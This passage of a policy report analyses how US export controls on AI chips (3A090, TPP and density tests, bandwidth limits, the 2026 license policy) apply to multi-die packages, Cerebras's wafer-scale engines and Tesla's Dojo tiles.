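3A090 and 4A090 both set their thresholds per integrated circuit, so their scope depends heavily on what that term includes. The 3A090 entry lists types of processor, such as GPUs and application-specific chips, and refers to an older entry for further examples. It does not mention a maximum size or number of dies.

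Other passages suggest that several dies in one package can be one integrated circuit. The exporter must calculate TPP over all processing units on the circuit and divide it by the area of its "logic dies", in the plural. The control list also covers design software for combining several dies into a "multi-chip" integrated circuit, and a note says this includes chiplets. The Bureau of Industry and Security published this version of the list in January 2025 in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, often known as the foundry rule.

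The bureau also uses the term "integrated circuit" for the parts inside a package. The foundry rule refers to "co-packaged integrated circuits with both HBM and logic integrated circuit", a phrase in which one integrated circuit contains another. HBM is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor.

The difference mattered a lot under the 2022 test. An example is a package with two dies of 500 square millimeters each, joined by a 10,000 GB/s link. Each die has a TPP of 3,000 and another 250 GB/s of links outside the package.

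| Unit | TPP | Density | Links that count | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each die | 3,000 | 6 | 10,250 GB/s | Not covered | Covered |
| Whole package | 6,000 | 6 | 500 GB/s | Not covered | Covered |

The package falls outside the 2022 test whether the rule applies to each die or to the whole package, because each die is too slow and the two together have too few external links. Under the 2023 test, the package exceeds the TPP limit and each die exceeds the density limit, so the manufacturer gains nothing from the ambiguity. The two measures work well together because TPP covers joined parts and density covers separated parts with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

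Once a wafer's function has been determined, Note 3 to the electronics chapter of the control list requires exporters to evaluate it, "finished or unfinished", against the parameters of the items in group 3A, which include ECCN 3A090. Manufacturers often ship wafers before cutting them into dies, and without the note a buyer could claim that an uncut wafer is not yet an integrated circuit. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the note in the same 2022 rule that created 3A090, explaining that several entries now controlled wafers.

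The note does not specify whether the exporter should evaluate each circuit on the wafer or the wafer as a whole. For ordinary wafers, it only makes sense to evaluate each circuit. Otherwise, a wafer with 600 phone processors, each with a TPP of 100, would have a total TPP of 60,000 and be a controlled AI product, although the buyer intends to cut it into harmless chips. When a manufacturer leaves the wafer whole and makes it work as one processor, as Cerebras does, both readings give the same result because there is only one circuit to evaluate.

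### The transistor count in the foundry rule

The foundry rule was written because foundries, the factories that make chips designed by other companies, cannot easily tell how fast a customer's chip will be. The customer may lie about it, and the foundry may have no right to analyze the design file. Even with the file, performance is hard to assess. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may not know how many dies the product will contain. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a customer could order dies below the level at which a foundry had to become suspicious, then have a packaging company build them into a product above the 3A090 limits.

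The bureau responded by requiring foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip they export falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers if it was made with an advanced process (the 16/14-nanometer generation or later, or any process with non-planar transistors). An exporter can overcome this presumption in two main ways. One is to show that the designer is on a government list of approved companies or, under certain conditions, has its headquarters in Taiwan or a friendly country. The other depends on the number of transistors in the chip.

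The transistor count applies to the "final packaged IC". A foundry that does the packaging itself outside China and certain other countries, or an approved packaging company, can attest that the product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The rule has no figure for 2028.

The company estimates the number of transistors on a die by multiplying the die's area by the maximum transistor density of the process. At 100 million transistors per square millimeter, the estimate for a 200-square-millimeter die is 20 billion. A package with one such die would be below the ceiling, but a package with two would exceed it, at 40 billion. The estimate can be much higher than the true number, so in borderline cases the company may work from the design file.

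For this report's question, the most important feature of the count is that its unit is the package. The bureau chose the package because a count per die would have let customers assemble large processors from small parts. It also wanted a number that factories could verify, because they know the area of each die and the process used to make it. The count is only a screening device. It doesn't measure speed or links, and a chip above the ceiling can still be below the 3A090 limits. The count also matters little for the best-known designers, because foundries can rely on approved companies' own statements of TPP and density, and the initial list of 33 approved companies included Nvidia, Cerebras and Tesla.

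### The return of bandwidth limits

In December 2024 the bureau introduced the first new bandwidth limit, which applied to HBM sold separately from processors. The controls, now paragraph c of 3A090, cover memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter of its package or stack. A stack of 100 square millimeters that delivers 800 GB/s provides 8 GB/s per square millimeter, four times the limit. The paragraph does not apply to HBM that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing, so a buyer could still obtain fast memory by buying a GPU that contained it.

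Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic performance to fit the 2023 limits but gave it 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Because the interconnect test no longer existed, Nvidia could also give it 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, more than twice that of the H800.

Memory bandwidth matters most during inference, when people use a finished model. To produce each token of an answer, a chip normally has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H20 can read 80 gigabytes of parameters 50 times per second and an H200 can do so 60 times, so with a model of that size they can produce at most 50 and 60 tokens per second for a single answer. The H200 is almost seven times as fast at arithmetic, so a limit on TPP had made the H20 a poor chip for training but left it competitive for inference.

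In April 2025 the US government informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD faced a similar requirement for its MI308. Such a letter binds the company that receives it and takes effect faster than a published rule, but it doesn't give other manufacturers a general threshold. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licenses.

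On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of more powerful chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, to China in return for a 25 percent fee, JD Supra reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January. Exporters still need a license, but the bureau no longer presumes it will refuse one if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth, including HBM, below 6,500 GB/s.

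Introl lists the H200 with a TPP of 15,832 and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, and the MI325X with 20,800 and 6 TB/s. The MI325X is 1 percent below the TPP limit, which suggests that officials set the limit to fit that chip. Nvidia's Rubin is far above the limits on both measures.

| Restriction | Bandwidth to memory | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090, 2022 | Does not count | 600 GB/s, if arithmetic also reaches its limit |
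| 3A991.p, 2022 | Does not count | 150 GB/s, on its own |
| 3A090.a and b, 2023 | No limit | No limit |
| 3A090.c, 2024 | 2 GB/s per square millimeter, for separate HBM | No limit |
| Letter to Nvidia, 2025 | Level of the H20 | Level of the H20 |
| License policy, 2026 | 6,500 GB/s | No limit, but exporters must report the figure |

The 2022 rule did not cover a chip that was below either of its limits, but the 2026 policy requires a chip to be below both of its own limits to qualify for the easier review. A manufacturer therefore cannot compensate for fast arithmetic by slowing down something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security also limits an exporter's shipments of a product to China to half of what it has shipped to American customers, measured in total TPP. Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample and confirm the specifications.

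The exporter must report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, among other specifications, and the laboratory must confirm it. The policy sets no limit on it. Officials can consider it when they review an application, but a chip with ten times the link speed of an H200 would qualify for the same review. The bandwidth limit in the 2026 rule therefore applies to memory and does not restrict the links needed for large training runs.

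The rule defines interconnect bandwidth more clearly than its predecessor did. It again adds up all inputs and outputs in both directions but leaves out "bandwidth to other ICs on the same package". In the example with two dies, the 10,000 GB/s link between them would not count, so the reported figure would be 250 GB/s for each die or 500 GB/s for the package. This exclusion settles the main question that the 2022 wording left open.

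The bureau also had to distinguish memory bandwidth from interconnect bandwidth, because a chip can reach distant memory through the same links it uses to communicate with other chips. An exporter may leave this traffic out of the DRAM figure if the interconnect figure includes it. Since only the DRAM figure has a limit, a manufacturer could in principle give a chip 6,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth inside its package and another 2,000 GB/s over external links, and the chip would still qualify. The additional 2,000 GB/s could not come from HBM inside the package, because the interconnect figure excludes everything there.

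## Cerebras: a whole wafer as one chip

The American company Cerebras Systems makes the only commercial processor that takes up almost an entire silicon wafer. Its Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE) resembles the grid of 64 joined dies in the first section because it does a great deal of arithmetic on one chip but has few connections to the outside. When the US limits on AI chips took effect in October 2022, Cerebras was selling the WSE-2, which had 25 times the threshold level of arithmetic performance. It was apparently well below the interconnect threshold, so the rule probably did not cover it. The 2023 rule has no interconnect test and easily covers the WSE-2.

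### How a wafer becomes one processor

Factories print circuits onto a wafer one rectangle at a time. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) gives 858 square millimeters as the largest area the equipment can expose at once. The factory repeats the pattern across the wafer and leaves narrow strips, called scribe lines, where a saw can later separate the dies.

Cerebras prints 84 identical dies in 12 columns and 7 rows and runs wires across the scribe lines between them. The wires end at the same positions on every die, so they meet those of the neighboring die. *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for Cerebras' stock market listing, states that the factory adds these connections as part of its existing process. The finished processor is a square of silicon 21.5 centimeters on each side, with an area of 46,225 square millimeters.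 Data can cross the 149 borders between neighboring dies without leaving the silicon.

Almost every wafer has some defects. A manufacturer of ordinary chips can discard the dies that contain them, but Cerebras would have to discard the whole wafer. It therefore divides the processor into very small cores, each with its own memory, and includes spares. The WSE-3 has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active, and the wiring routes data around the defective ones. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras orders custom masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers, and that nearly all wafers are usable, although the additional masks raise the cost considerably.

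Power has to enter through the face of the wafer because the edges are too far from the middle. The WSE-3 uses about 25 kilowatts at roughly one volt, so it draws about 25,000 amperes. Cerebras places 84 power converters behind the wafer, one for each die. On the other side, a copper plate presses against the silicon, and water flowing through channels in the plate carries away about 54 watts per square centimeter. The circuit board and the silicon expand at different rates as they warm, and over 21.5 centimeters the difference could crack an ordinary package, so Cerebras puts a flexible connector between the two and lets the copper plate slide against the wafer.

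### Bandwidth inside the wafer and at its edge

Each CS-2 computer contains one WSE-2, and each CS-3 contains one WSE-3. The newest system, the CS-4, is a rack with three WSE-3 Turbo processors, which are faster than the WSE-3. Most of the figures below come from ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026). One petabyte per second (PB/s) is a million gigabytes per second, and one petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second.

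| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Active cores | 850,000 | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| On-wafer memory | 40 GB | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Bandwidth to that memory | 20 PB/s | 21 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Links between cores | 27.5 PB/s | 26.8 PB/s | 53.5 PB/s |
| Network, one direction | 150 GB/s (assumed) | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic, advertised | 75 petaflops | 125 petaflops | 250 petaflops |
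| 16-bit arithmetic, dense | 7.5 petaflops | 15.6 petaflops | 31.3 petaflops |

The network figure for the WSE-3 is calculated from the CS-3's twelve Ethernet ports, each running at 100 gigabits per second. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *System Specifications* lists these ports for the CS-3 that the center operates. Lockwood's technical notes describe the CS-2's links as 100-gigabit Ethernet too, and the table assumes that the CS-2 also has twelve.

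The WSE-3's advertised arithmetic speed is a sparse rate, which assumes that software can skip seven of every eight multiplications, so Xie and colleagues divide it by eight to get the dense rate. For the WSE-2, the ratio was ten to one, which agrees with the 7,500 trillion operations per second in TechInsights' *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. The lower figure for the WSE-3 also fits the hardware. According to Lockwood, each core can work on eight 16-bit numbers at once, so 900,000 cores would reach 15.6 petaflops at about 1.1 gigahertz, an ordinary clock speed for such a chip.

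By the figures in the table, the links between the WSE-3's cores carry almost 180,000 times as much data as its network ports, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. The internal figure adds up every short link between neighboring cores, and data crossing the wafer has to pass through hundreds of them. A fairer comparison counts only the links that cross the middle of the wafer. If the cores form a square grid and each divides its bandwidth evenly among four neighbors, there are about 950 such links, with a total bandwidth of 7 TB/s. The network ports carry 0.3 TB/s in both directions combined. By this rough estimate, the two halves of the wafer can exchange data with each other more than 20 times as fast as the wafer can with the outside world.

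The edge is slow because of how Cerebras builds the wafer. All 84 dies have to be identical for their wires to meet, so adding more transceivers for external links would put them on every die, including the 50 in the interior that could not use them. Xie and colleagues estimate that each transceiver takes up 1 to 3 square millimeters, and data moving between cores would have to go around it. Cerebras is working on a second wafer with optical transceivers that it would bond to the face of the first. That would avoid the edge, but the heat-sensitive optical parts would sit directly against a very hot processor.

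Cerebras had a technical reason for its slow links, unlike Nvidia with the A800 and H800. It introduced its first wafer-scale processor in 2019, three years before the rule.

### The 2022 test

The WSE-2's dense rate of 7,500 trillion operations per second, multiplied by 16 bits, gives an arithmetic score of 120,000. Its twelve 100-gigabit-per-second ports carry 150 GB/s in each direction, or 300 GB/s in total, which is half the interconnect threshold of 600 GB/s. Since a chip had to reach both thresholds, an exporter needed a license to send an A100 to China but apparently not to send a WSE-2, which has 24 times the score. Other controls, such as those on items for supercomputers, could still have applied.

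This result is a reading of the rule's text, not a documented decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It depends partly on where the chip's inputs and outputs are. Auxiliary chips beside the wafer convert its signals to Ethernet, so strictly the rule would have counted the traffic between the wafer and these chips. Xie and colleagues give 1.2 terabits per second for traffic leaving the WSE-3's package, the same as for the Ethernet ports. The actual rate would have to be twice that to reach the threshold.

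The WSE-3 Turbo, by contrast, would have needed a license. It is the same silicon as the WSE-3 with twice the clock speed, which also doubles the speed of its external links to 2.4 terabits per second, according to Xie, Shan and Chu's *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (2026). That is 300 GB/s in each direction, or exactly 600 GB/s in total. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras described the 2.4 terabits as the "aggregate" bandwidth from each wafer. If this figure already combined both directions, the total would be only 300 GB/s. But Cerebras presents it as twice the CS-3's bandwidth, and the CS-3's figure is for one direction.

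The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the threshold rate, so an exporter of a bare WSE-3 would have had to consider whether a customer with better power and cooling could run it at the Turbo's speed.

### The 2023 test

The WSE-3 has a TPP of 250,000, or 52 times the main threshold of the 2023 rule. Using the advertised rate would give 2 million, which is eight times too high, but the wafer exceeds the threshold either way.

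Performance density alone would be a poor test for these wafers. The WSE-3 has a density of 5.4, below the upper threshold of 5.92, and the WSE-2 has a density of only 2.6. Memory lowers the density because it takes up about half of the wafer without adding any arithmetic. But the low density does not exempt the wafers, because 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its density.

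The result would be less clear if officials treated each of the 84 dies as a separate integrated circuit.

| Unit | TPP | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-2, whole wafer | 120,000 | 2.6 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
| WSE-2, one die | 1,430 | 2.6 | Not covered | Not covered |
| WSE-3, whole wafer | 250,000 | 5.4 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
| WSE-3, one die | 2,980 | 5.4 | Not covered | 3A090.b |
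| WSE-3 Turbo, whole wafer | 500,000 | 10.8 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| WSE-3 Turbo, one die | 5,950 | 10.8 | Covered | 3A090.a |

Under the 2022 test, counting each die as a separate chip would not have brought the WSE-2 or WSE-3 under control, because each die has very fast links to its neighbors but its arithmetic is too slow. Under the 2023 test, it would free the WSE-2 from control completely. This would be an odd reading of the rule, since Cerebras sells, powers and cools the wafer as one unit and its own filing calls the wafer "a single massive processor".

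Cerebras is less consistent when it compares its products with Nvidia's. In its filing, it describes the WSE-3 as 58 times larger than a B200 "chip", meaning one of the two dies in Nvidia's package, but says it has 19 times more transistors than the whole package. The wafer has only about 29 times the area of the package.

The license policy of January 2026 would not help Cerebras sell the WSE-3 in China either, because the chip's TPP is 12 times the limit for the easier review. The policy's other limit, on DRAM bandwidth, does not affect the WSE-3, because it stores its data in SRAM, a faster type of memory on the processor itself. Its 21 PB/s of SRAM bandwidth does not count toward that limit. A smaller chip of the same type could meet both limits while having far more memory bandwidth than the policy allows for DRAM.

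### Weight streaming

The WSE-3 has about 16 times the TPP of an Nvidia H100 but less than a third of its link bandwidth. Whether it can still train large models depends on what data has to move on and off the wafer. With 44 GB of memory, one wafer cannot hold even a 25-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, and training also needs memory for other values.

In 2021 Cerebras introduced weight streaming, which keeps the intermediate results for each text on the wafer and passes the model's weights (its parameters) through it (Trader, 2021, *Wafer Scale to 'Brain-Scale'*). GPUs normally do the reverse, keeping the weights in their memory and passing the intermediate results from layer to layer.

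The weights are stored in MemoryX, a separate unit that combines DRAM with cheaper flash memory. Flash is slow, but James (2021), a co-founder of Cerebras, explains that training uses the layers in a predictable order, which makes the combination fast enough. A network called SwarmX connects MemoryX to the wafers. One training step works as follows:

1. MemoryX sends out the weights of the first layer, and SwarmX copies them to every wafer.
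2. Each wafer applies these weights to its own share of the text. It keeps the results and discards the weights.
3. The system repeats this for every layer, and each wafer compares the model's output with the correct text.
4. MemoryX sends the layers again in reverse order. For each layer, the wafers calculate how the weights should change and send these corrections, called gradients, back to SwarmX.
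5. SwarmX adds up the gradients from all wafers, and MemoryX uses the sum to update the weights.

The frequent exchanges of tensor parallelism happen between cores on the same wafer, where limits on external links do not apply. The traffic across the wafer's edge is data-parallel, since every wafer uses the same weights on different text. Chieng emphasizes in her notes on the method that a customer can therefore choose the number of wafers independently of model size.

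MemoryX also reduces traffic on the links. Cerebras offered it in sizes from 4 terabytes, for models with 200 billion parameters, to 2.4 petabytes, for 120 trillion. Both work out to 20 bytes per parameter. Only the two-byte weights and their gradients have to cross the links, and the other values needed for the update can stay in MemoryX.

A model with 13 billion parameters has 26 GB of weights at two bytes each. Sending them to the wafer at 150 GB/s takes 0.17 seconds. Each training step requires sending them twice, for a total of 0.35 seconds. The gradients travel in the opposite direction during the second transfer, so they add little time.

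For a single sequence of 4,096 tokens, the WSE-3's arithmetic takes only 0.02 seconds at its peak rate, so the wafer would be idle for most of the step. But the system has to send the weights to the wafer only twice per step, however much text the wafer processes with them. With 17 sequences, the arithmetic takes 0.35 seconds, as long as the data transfer, and the system can transfer the weights of one layer while the wafer works on another. This number of sequences does not depend on the size of the model, because a model with ten times as many parameters requires ten times as much data transfer and ten times as much arithmetic.

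On-wafer memory sets a tighter limit. During the first half of the step, the wafer must save at least one set of intermediate results per layer for use in the second half. A typical 13-billion-parameter model with 40 layers and a width of 5,120 needs 28 GB for 17 sequences, which fits in the WSE-3's 44 GB. The 64-billion-parameter model from the first section, with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, needs 5.4 GB per sequence, so only eight fit. The arithmetic for eight sequences takes 0.8 seconds, but the transfers take 1.7 seconds, so the wafer is idle for half of the step. Software can save fewer results and recalculate the rest, but this takes more arithmetic.

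Two wafers could instead split every layer between them, as GPUs do over NVLink (tensor parallelism). For the 64-billion-parameter model, each wafer would have to send about 21 GB per sequence, which would take 143 milliseconds at 150 GB/s, while the arithmetic would take only 51 milliseconds. This makes the split impractical, so a limit on edge bandwidth does constrain Cerebras when it comes to tensor parallelism between wafers.

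### The Condor Galaxy clusters

Cerebras used these methods in Condor Galaxy, a series of clusters built with G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. DCD's *Cerebras unveils four trillion transistor giant chip, targets generative AI* reported a deal worth $900 million. When the WSE-3 launched in 2024, the partners had completed the second cluster and were building the third. Condor Galaxy 3 has 64 CS-3s and an advertised speed of 8 exaflops (8,000 petaflops), according to Wccftech's *Cerebras Intros 3rd Gen Wafer-Scale Chip For AI*, but its dense speed is one exaflop. Its total TPP equals that of about 1,000 H100s.

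At that speed, the arithmetic to train GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, would take less than four days at peak. Real training would take longer, but the calculation shows that the 2022 test could have left out chips that could handle serious training runs in groups of a few dozen. An importer of 64 CS-2s would have had half that speed and no chip above the interconnect limit.

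The partners trained Jais, an Arabic and English language model with 13 billion parameters, on the first Condor Galaxy cluster. This result shows that wafers with slow external links can train a useful model, but not that they can do so efficiently at the size of today's largest models. Cerebras, which sells the systems, claims in its filing that it and its partners have trained "some of the largest models in the industry" and that many customers have trained more than ten times as fast as on GPU systems of the same generation.

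At the WSE-3's launch, Cerebras advertised clusters of up to 2,048 systems and models of up to 24 trillion parameters. The second figure mostly reflects how much MemoryX can store. At two bytes each, 24 trillion weights occupy 48 terabytes and take 320 seconds to cross a 150 GB/s link. They have to cross it twice per training step, so each step would take at least 640 seconds (about 11 minutes), and 100,000 steps would take about two years. If many of the weights were zero, Cerebras could shorten the transfers by having MemoryX send only the nonzero ones.

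Large clusters also need a lot of text in each training step. With 17 sequences per wafer, 64 wafers process 4.5 million tokens per step, and 2,048 wafers process 143 million. Beyond a certain point, adding more text to a step does little to speed up training.

### Current products and main uses

Cerebras now sells its hardware mainly for inference. It rents computing power through its cloud service and sells complete systems to customers who want to keep their data on site. In January 2026 it announced a contract worth more than $20 billion under which OpenAI will use 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity. In August, OpenAI introduced an "Ultrafast" mode that runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on Cerebras hardware at roughly 14 times the usual speed, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

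The wafer suits this work because it can read a model's weights from memory thousands of times faster than a GPU. A model too large for one wafer needs several, each holding some of the layers, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Cerebras spreads Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, over four wafers, according to Xie and colleagues.

Very little data has to pass between wafers. For each token of a model with a width of 8,192, a wafer sends 16 kilobytes to the next, which takes a tenth of a microsecond at 150 GB/s. The network itself added a delay of 5 microseconds with the CS-3. Across 20 wafers, these delays add up to about 100 microseconds per token, a tenth of the time available for each token at 1,000 tokens per second. Only an extremely low cap on bandwidth would have much effect on such a system.

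Memory is again the more serious limit. A wafer must also store the results computed for earlier tokens in each conversation, and this cache grows with text length and the number of users. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Xie and colleagues estimate that Cerebras would need at least 20 wafers to handle texts of a million tokens, and around 40 to serve 256 requests at once.

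Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4 on August 18, 2026, with first shipments planned for the same quarter. Besides Ethernet, it offers direct links between wafers that reduce the delay to 2 microseconds. It can also work with other companies' accelerators, such as AMD's Helios racks or Amazon's Trainium chips, which process the user's question and send the resulting cache to the wafers. The wafers then generate the answer. Because the cache is much larger than the data for a single token, this arrangement makes edge bandwidth more important for Cerebras than before.

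According to ServeTheHome, Cerebras said at Hot Chips that the CS-5 would follow in 2027 and that the later CS-6 would stack DRAM on top of the processor. The wafer would then have DRAM bandwidth that counts under rules like the 2026 license policy.

### Export licenses for the United Arab Emirates

Cerebras's largest customers have been in the United Arab Emirates. G42 accounted for 85 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2024. In 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi accounted for 62 percent and G42 for 24 percent, according to EnterpriseAM. The US government investigated G42's minority stake in Cerebras because of G42's ties to China, and cleared the investment after Cerebras converted the stake into non-voting shares.

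Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses* (2024) reported that Cerebras disclosed a license to export CS-2 systems to G42 in its first prospectus, in 2024. The systems it had sold to G42 by then were in the United States and needed no export license. A foreign customer could thus pay for a large cluster and use it remotely without the hardware leaving the country. In its 2026 filing, Cerebras writes that it is monitoring the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that could affect such access.

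By May 2026 Cerebras had licenses to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the future CS-4 to G42 and MBZUAI. The licenses require Cerebras and its customers to take strict security measures against diversion and misuse. If Cerebras or a customer fails to comply, the government can revoke a license even after Cerebras has manufactured the systems.

The filing also says that licenses became necessary in October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its requirements to "certain components of our products" for three groups of countries, one of which included the UAE. Cerebras does not name a control-list entry in this explanation. The components appear to include the WSE, under 3A090.a, and the complete systems appear to fall under 4A090, but this is an inference from the rule and the wafer's TPP.

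The licenses do not show how officials treated the WSE-2 under the 2022 test, because that rule restricted chips for China and the requirement for the UAE began only with the 2023 test.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE out of the country group that Cerebras had cited and into one with more license exceptions. This may allow Cerebras to ship some systems without individual licenses. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises exporters to check first that the recipient and all end users are on an approved list, which companies in the UAE can apply to join.

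Where a license limits quantities, the unit matters. A CS-4 has three wafers, each twice as fast as a CS-3's, so a quota of 100 systems would allow six times as much arithmetic in CS-4s as in CS-3s. The Commerce Department used a different unit when it authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, in Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The number of Cerebras wafers that would equal this amount depends on the measure:

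| Measure of equivalence | GB300s per WSE-3 | WSE-3s equal to 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 4 | 8,400 |
| Memory bandwidth | About 2,600 | 13 |
| External links | One sixth | 210,000 |

The first row uses Xie and colleagues' dense four-bit rate of 15 petaflops for the GB300, which gives a TPP of 60,000. The second assumes the GB300 has the same memory bandwidth as the B200, and the third compares the wafer's 150 GB/s with NVLink's 900 GB/s in each direction. TPP is the most sensible of the three measures for a limit on total computing power, and by that measure the equivalent would be 8,400 wafers, more than 130 times the number in Condor Galaxy 3.

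## Tesla's Dojo: twenty-five chips joined in one tile

Tesla designed the Dojo supercomputer to train its self-driving software. Its building block is the training tile, a module of 25 processor dies that exchange data almost as if they were one. Unlike Cerebras, which leaves its dies joined on the wafer, Tesla uses dies that have already been cut apart, so a rule could treat either the die or the tile as the chip. The US tests of 2022 and 2023 would cover Dojo either way, though the 2022 test would do so only because Tesla gave the tile very fast external links. These classifications are hypothetical because Tesla built Dojo for its own use.

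### How the tile works

Talpes, Williams and Das Sarma described the D1 die in *The Microarchitecture of Tesla's Exa-Scale Computer* at the Hot Chips conference in 2022. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the die with a 7-nanometer process. It measures 645 square millimeters and contains 354 small processors, each with its own memory. Transceivers along all four sides carry 2 TB/s per side.

TSMC places 25 of these dies on a carrier wafer in a five-by-five grid and connects them with its integrated fan-out technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's wafer-sized Dojo processor is in production*. Fan-out packaging adds layers of wiring that extend beyond the edges of each die. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* describes the result as a wafer-sized fan-out package. Up to 15 kilowatts of power enters the tile vertically, while data travels horizontally between the dies.

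The main advantage over an uncut wafer like Cerebras's is that the manufacturer can test the dies and discard those that fail completely before assembling the tile. Tesla's software avoids defective processors within the remaining dies.

Separate dies can also differ from one another. *Super-Compute System Scaling for ML Training*, by Chang, Kurian and colleagues, lists 40 input/output dies in each tile besides the 25 D1s. Tesla could therefore put long-distance transceivers only where it needed them, which Cerebras cannot do with its identical dies. Together, the D1s in a tile have about a third of the area of Cerebras's WSE-3, but the tile has 120 times the external bandwidth.

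| | D1 die | Training tile | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 dies | 1 | 25 | About 3,000 |
| On-chip memory | 440 MB | 11 GB | 1.3 TB |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 0.36 petaflops | 9 petaflops | About 1,000 petaflops |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 0.022 petaflops | 0.55 petaflops | About 66 petaflops |
| External bandwidth, one direction | 8 TB/s | 18 TB/s | About 13 TB/s |

The number of dies in the full system is calculated from its total memory. The system's external bandwidth covers its links to host computers and is estimated from about 400 interface cards at 32 GB/s each. For the tile's bandwidth, Talpes and colleagues give 4.5 TB/s per side, while Chang and colleagues give 9 TB/s per side and 36 TB/s in total. The larger figures probably combine both directions.

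A tile has 25 times the arithmetic throughput of a single D1 die but only slightly more than twice the external bandwidth. Most of the D1s' links connect to other D1s in the same tile.

### Why Tesla needed fast edges

The tile has no DRAM. Tesla put the DRAM on interface cards at the edges of the system, each with 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory. Five cards can serve one side of a tile and deliver 4.5 TB/s. Tiles in the middle of the system receive data through other tiles, so every tile needs fast links on all sides.

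These links also let Tesla split a single layer of a model across tiles, which is called tensor parallelism. Chang and colleagues describe a system that does this for some layers. It stores one copy of the model's parameters and sends each layer's parameters to the tiles just before they need them.

The links between tiles are fast enough to make tensor parallelism practical. If two tiles split every layer of the 64-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections, each has to send about 21 GB per sequence of text. That takes 5 milliseconds at 4.5 TB/s, while the arithmetic takes 87 milliseconds at peak speed. The same transfers between two WSE-3 wafers would take 143 milliseconds. This calculation leaves out the time to fetch parameters from DRAM.

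A message that crosses the full Dojo system from tile to tile may need about 30 hops, so Tesla added an Ethernet network that reduces this to about four. But each interface card has only 50 GB/s of Ethernet bandwidth. Talpes and colleagues advise programmers to keep most communication local and to use long routes only for synchronization and all-reduces.

### The 2022 and 2023 tests

A D1 can perform 362 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 5,792, about a fifth above the main threshold of 4,800. A tile has a TPP of 144,800. Both have a performance density of 9.0 if the area includes only the D1s.

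If the rule applies to each die, a D1 in the center of the tile has 16,000 GB/s of links in both directions, all to neighboring dies. If it applies to the whole tile, links between dies are internal, so the 160,000 GB/s across the 40 borders between neighboring D1s does not count. The tile's external links still provide 36,000 GB/s, 60 times the 2022 threshold.

The table adds two hypothetical designs. In one, Tesla limits the tile's external links to a total of 500 GB/s. In the other, it also makes the D1s 20 percent slower.

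| Design | Unit | TPP | Links that count | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dojo as built | D1 | 5,792 | 16,000 GB/s | Covered | 3A090.a |
| Dojo as built | Tile | 144,800 | 36,000 GB/s | Covered | 3A090.a |
| Slow edges | D1 | 5,792 | 16,000 GB/s | Covered | 3A090.a |
| Slow edges | Tile | 144,800 | 500 GB/s | Not covered | 3A090.a |
| Slow edges and slower dies | D1 | 4,634 | 16,000 GB/s | Not covered | 3A090.a |
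| Slow edges and slower dies | Tile | 115,840 | 500 GB/s | Not covered | 3A090.a |

If only the tile's edges are slow, the 2022 result depends on whether the test is applied to the die or the tile. The D1 die has enough processing performance and link bandwidth to need a license, and a tile containing it would fall under 4A090. The tile treated as a single unit has too little external bandwidth to meet the test. If the dies are slower too, the design escapes the 2022 test on either reading, as the WSE-2 apparently did. The 2023 test covers all six cases, because even a die below the TPP threshold has a performance density of 7.2, above the limit of 5.92.

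Whether the product is a single chip or a tile also matters under the license policy of January 2026. A D1 sold separately would meet both limits for the easier review, since its TPP is below 21,000 and it has no DRAM attached. A tile's TPP would be almost seven times the limit. The policy applies only to commercially available products, according to Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), so Tesla would first have had to put the D1 on the market.

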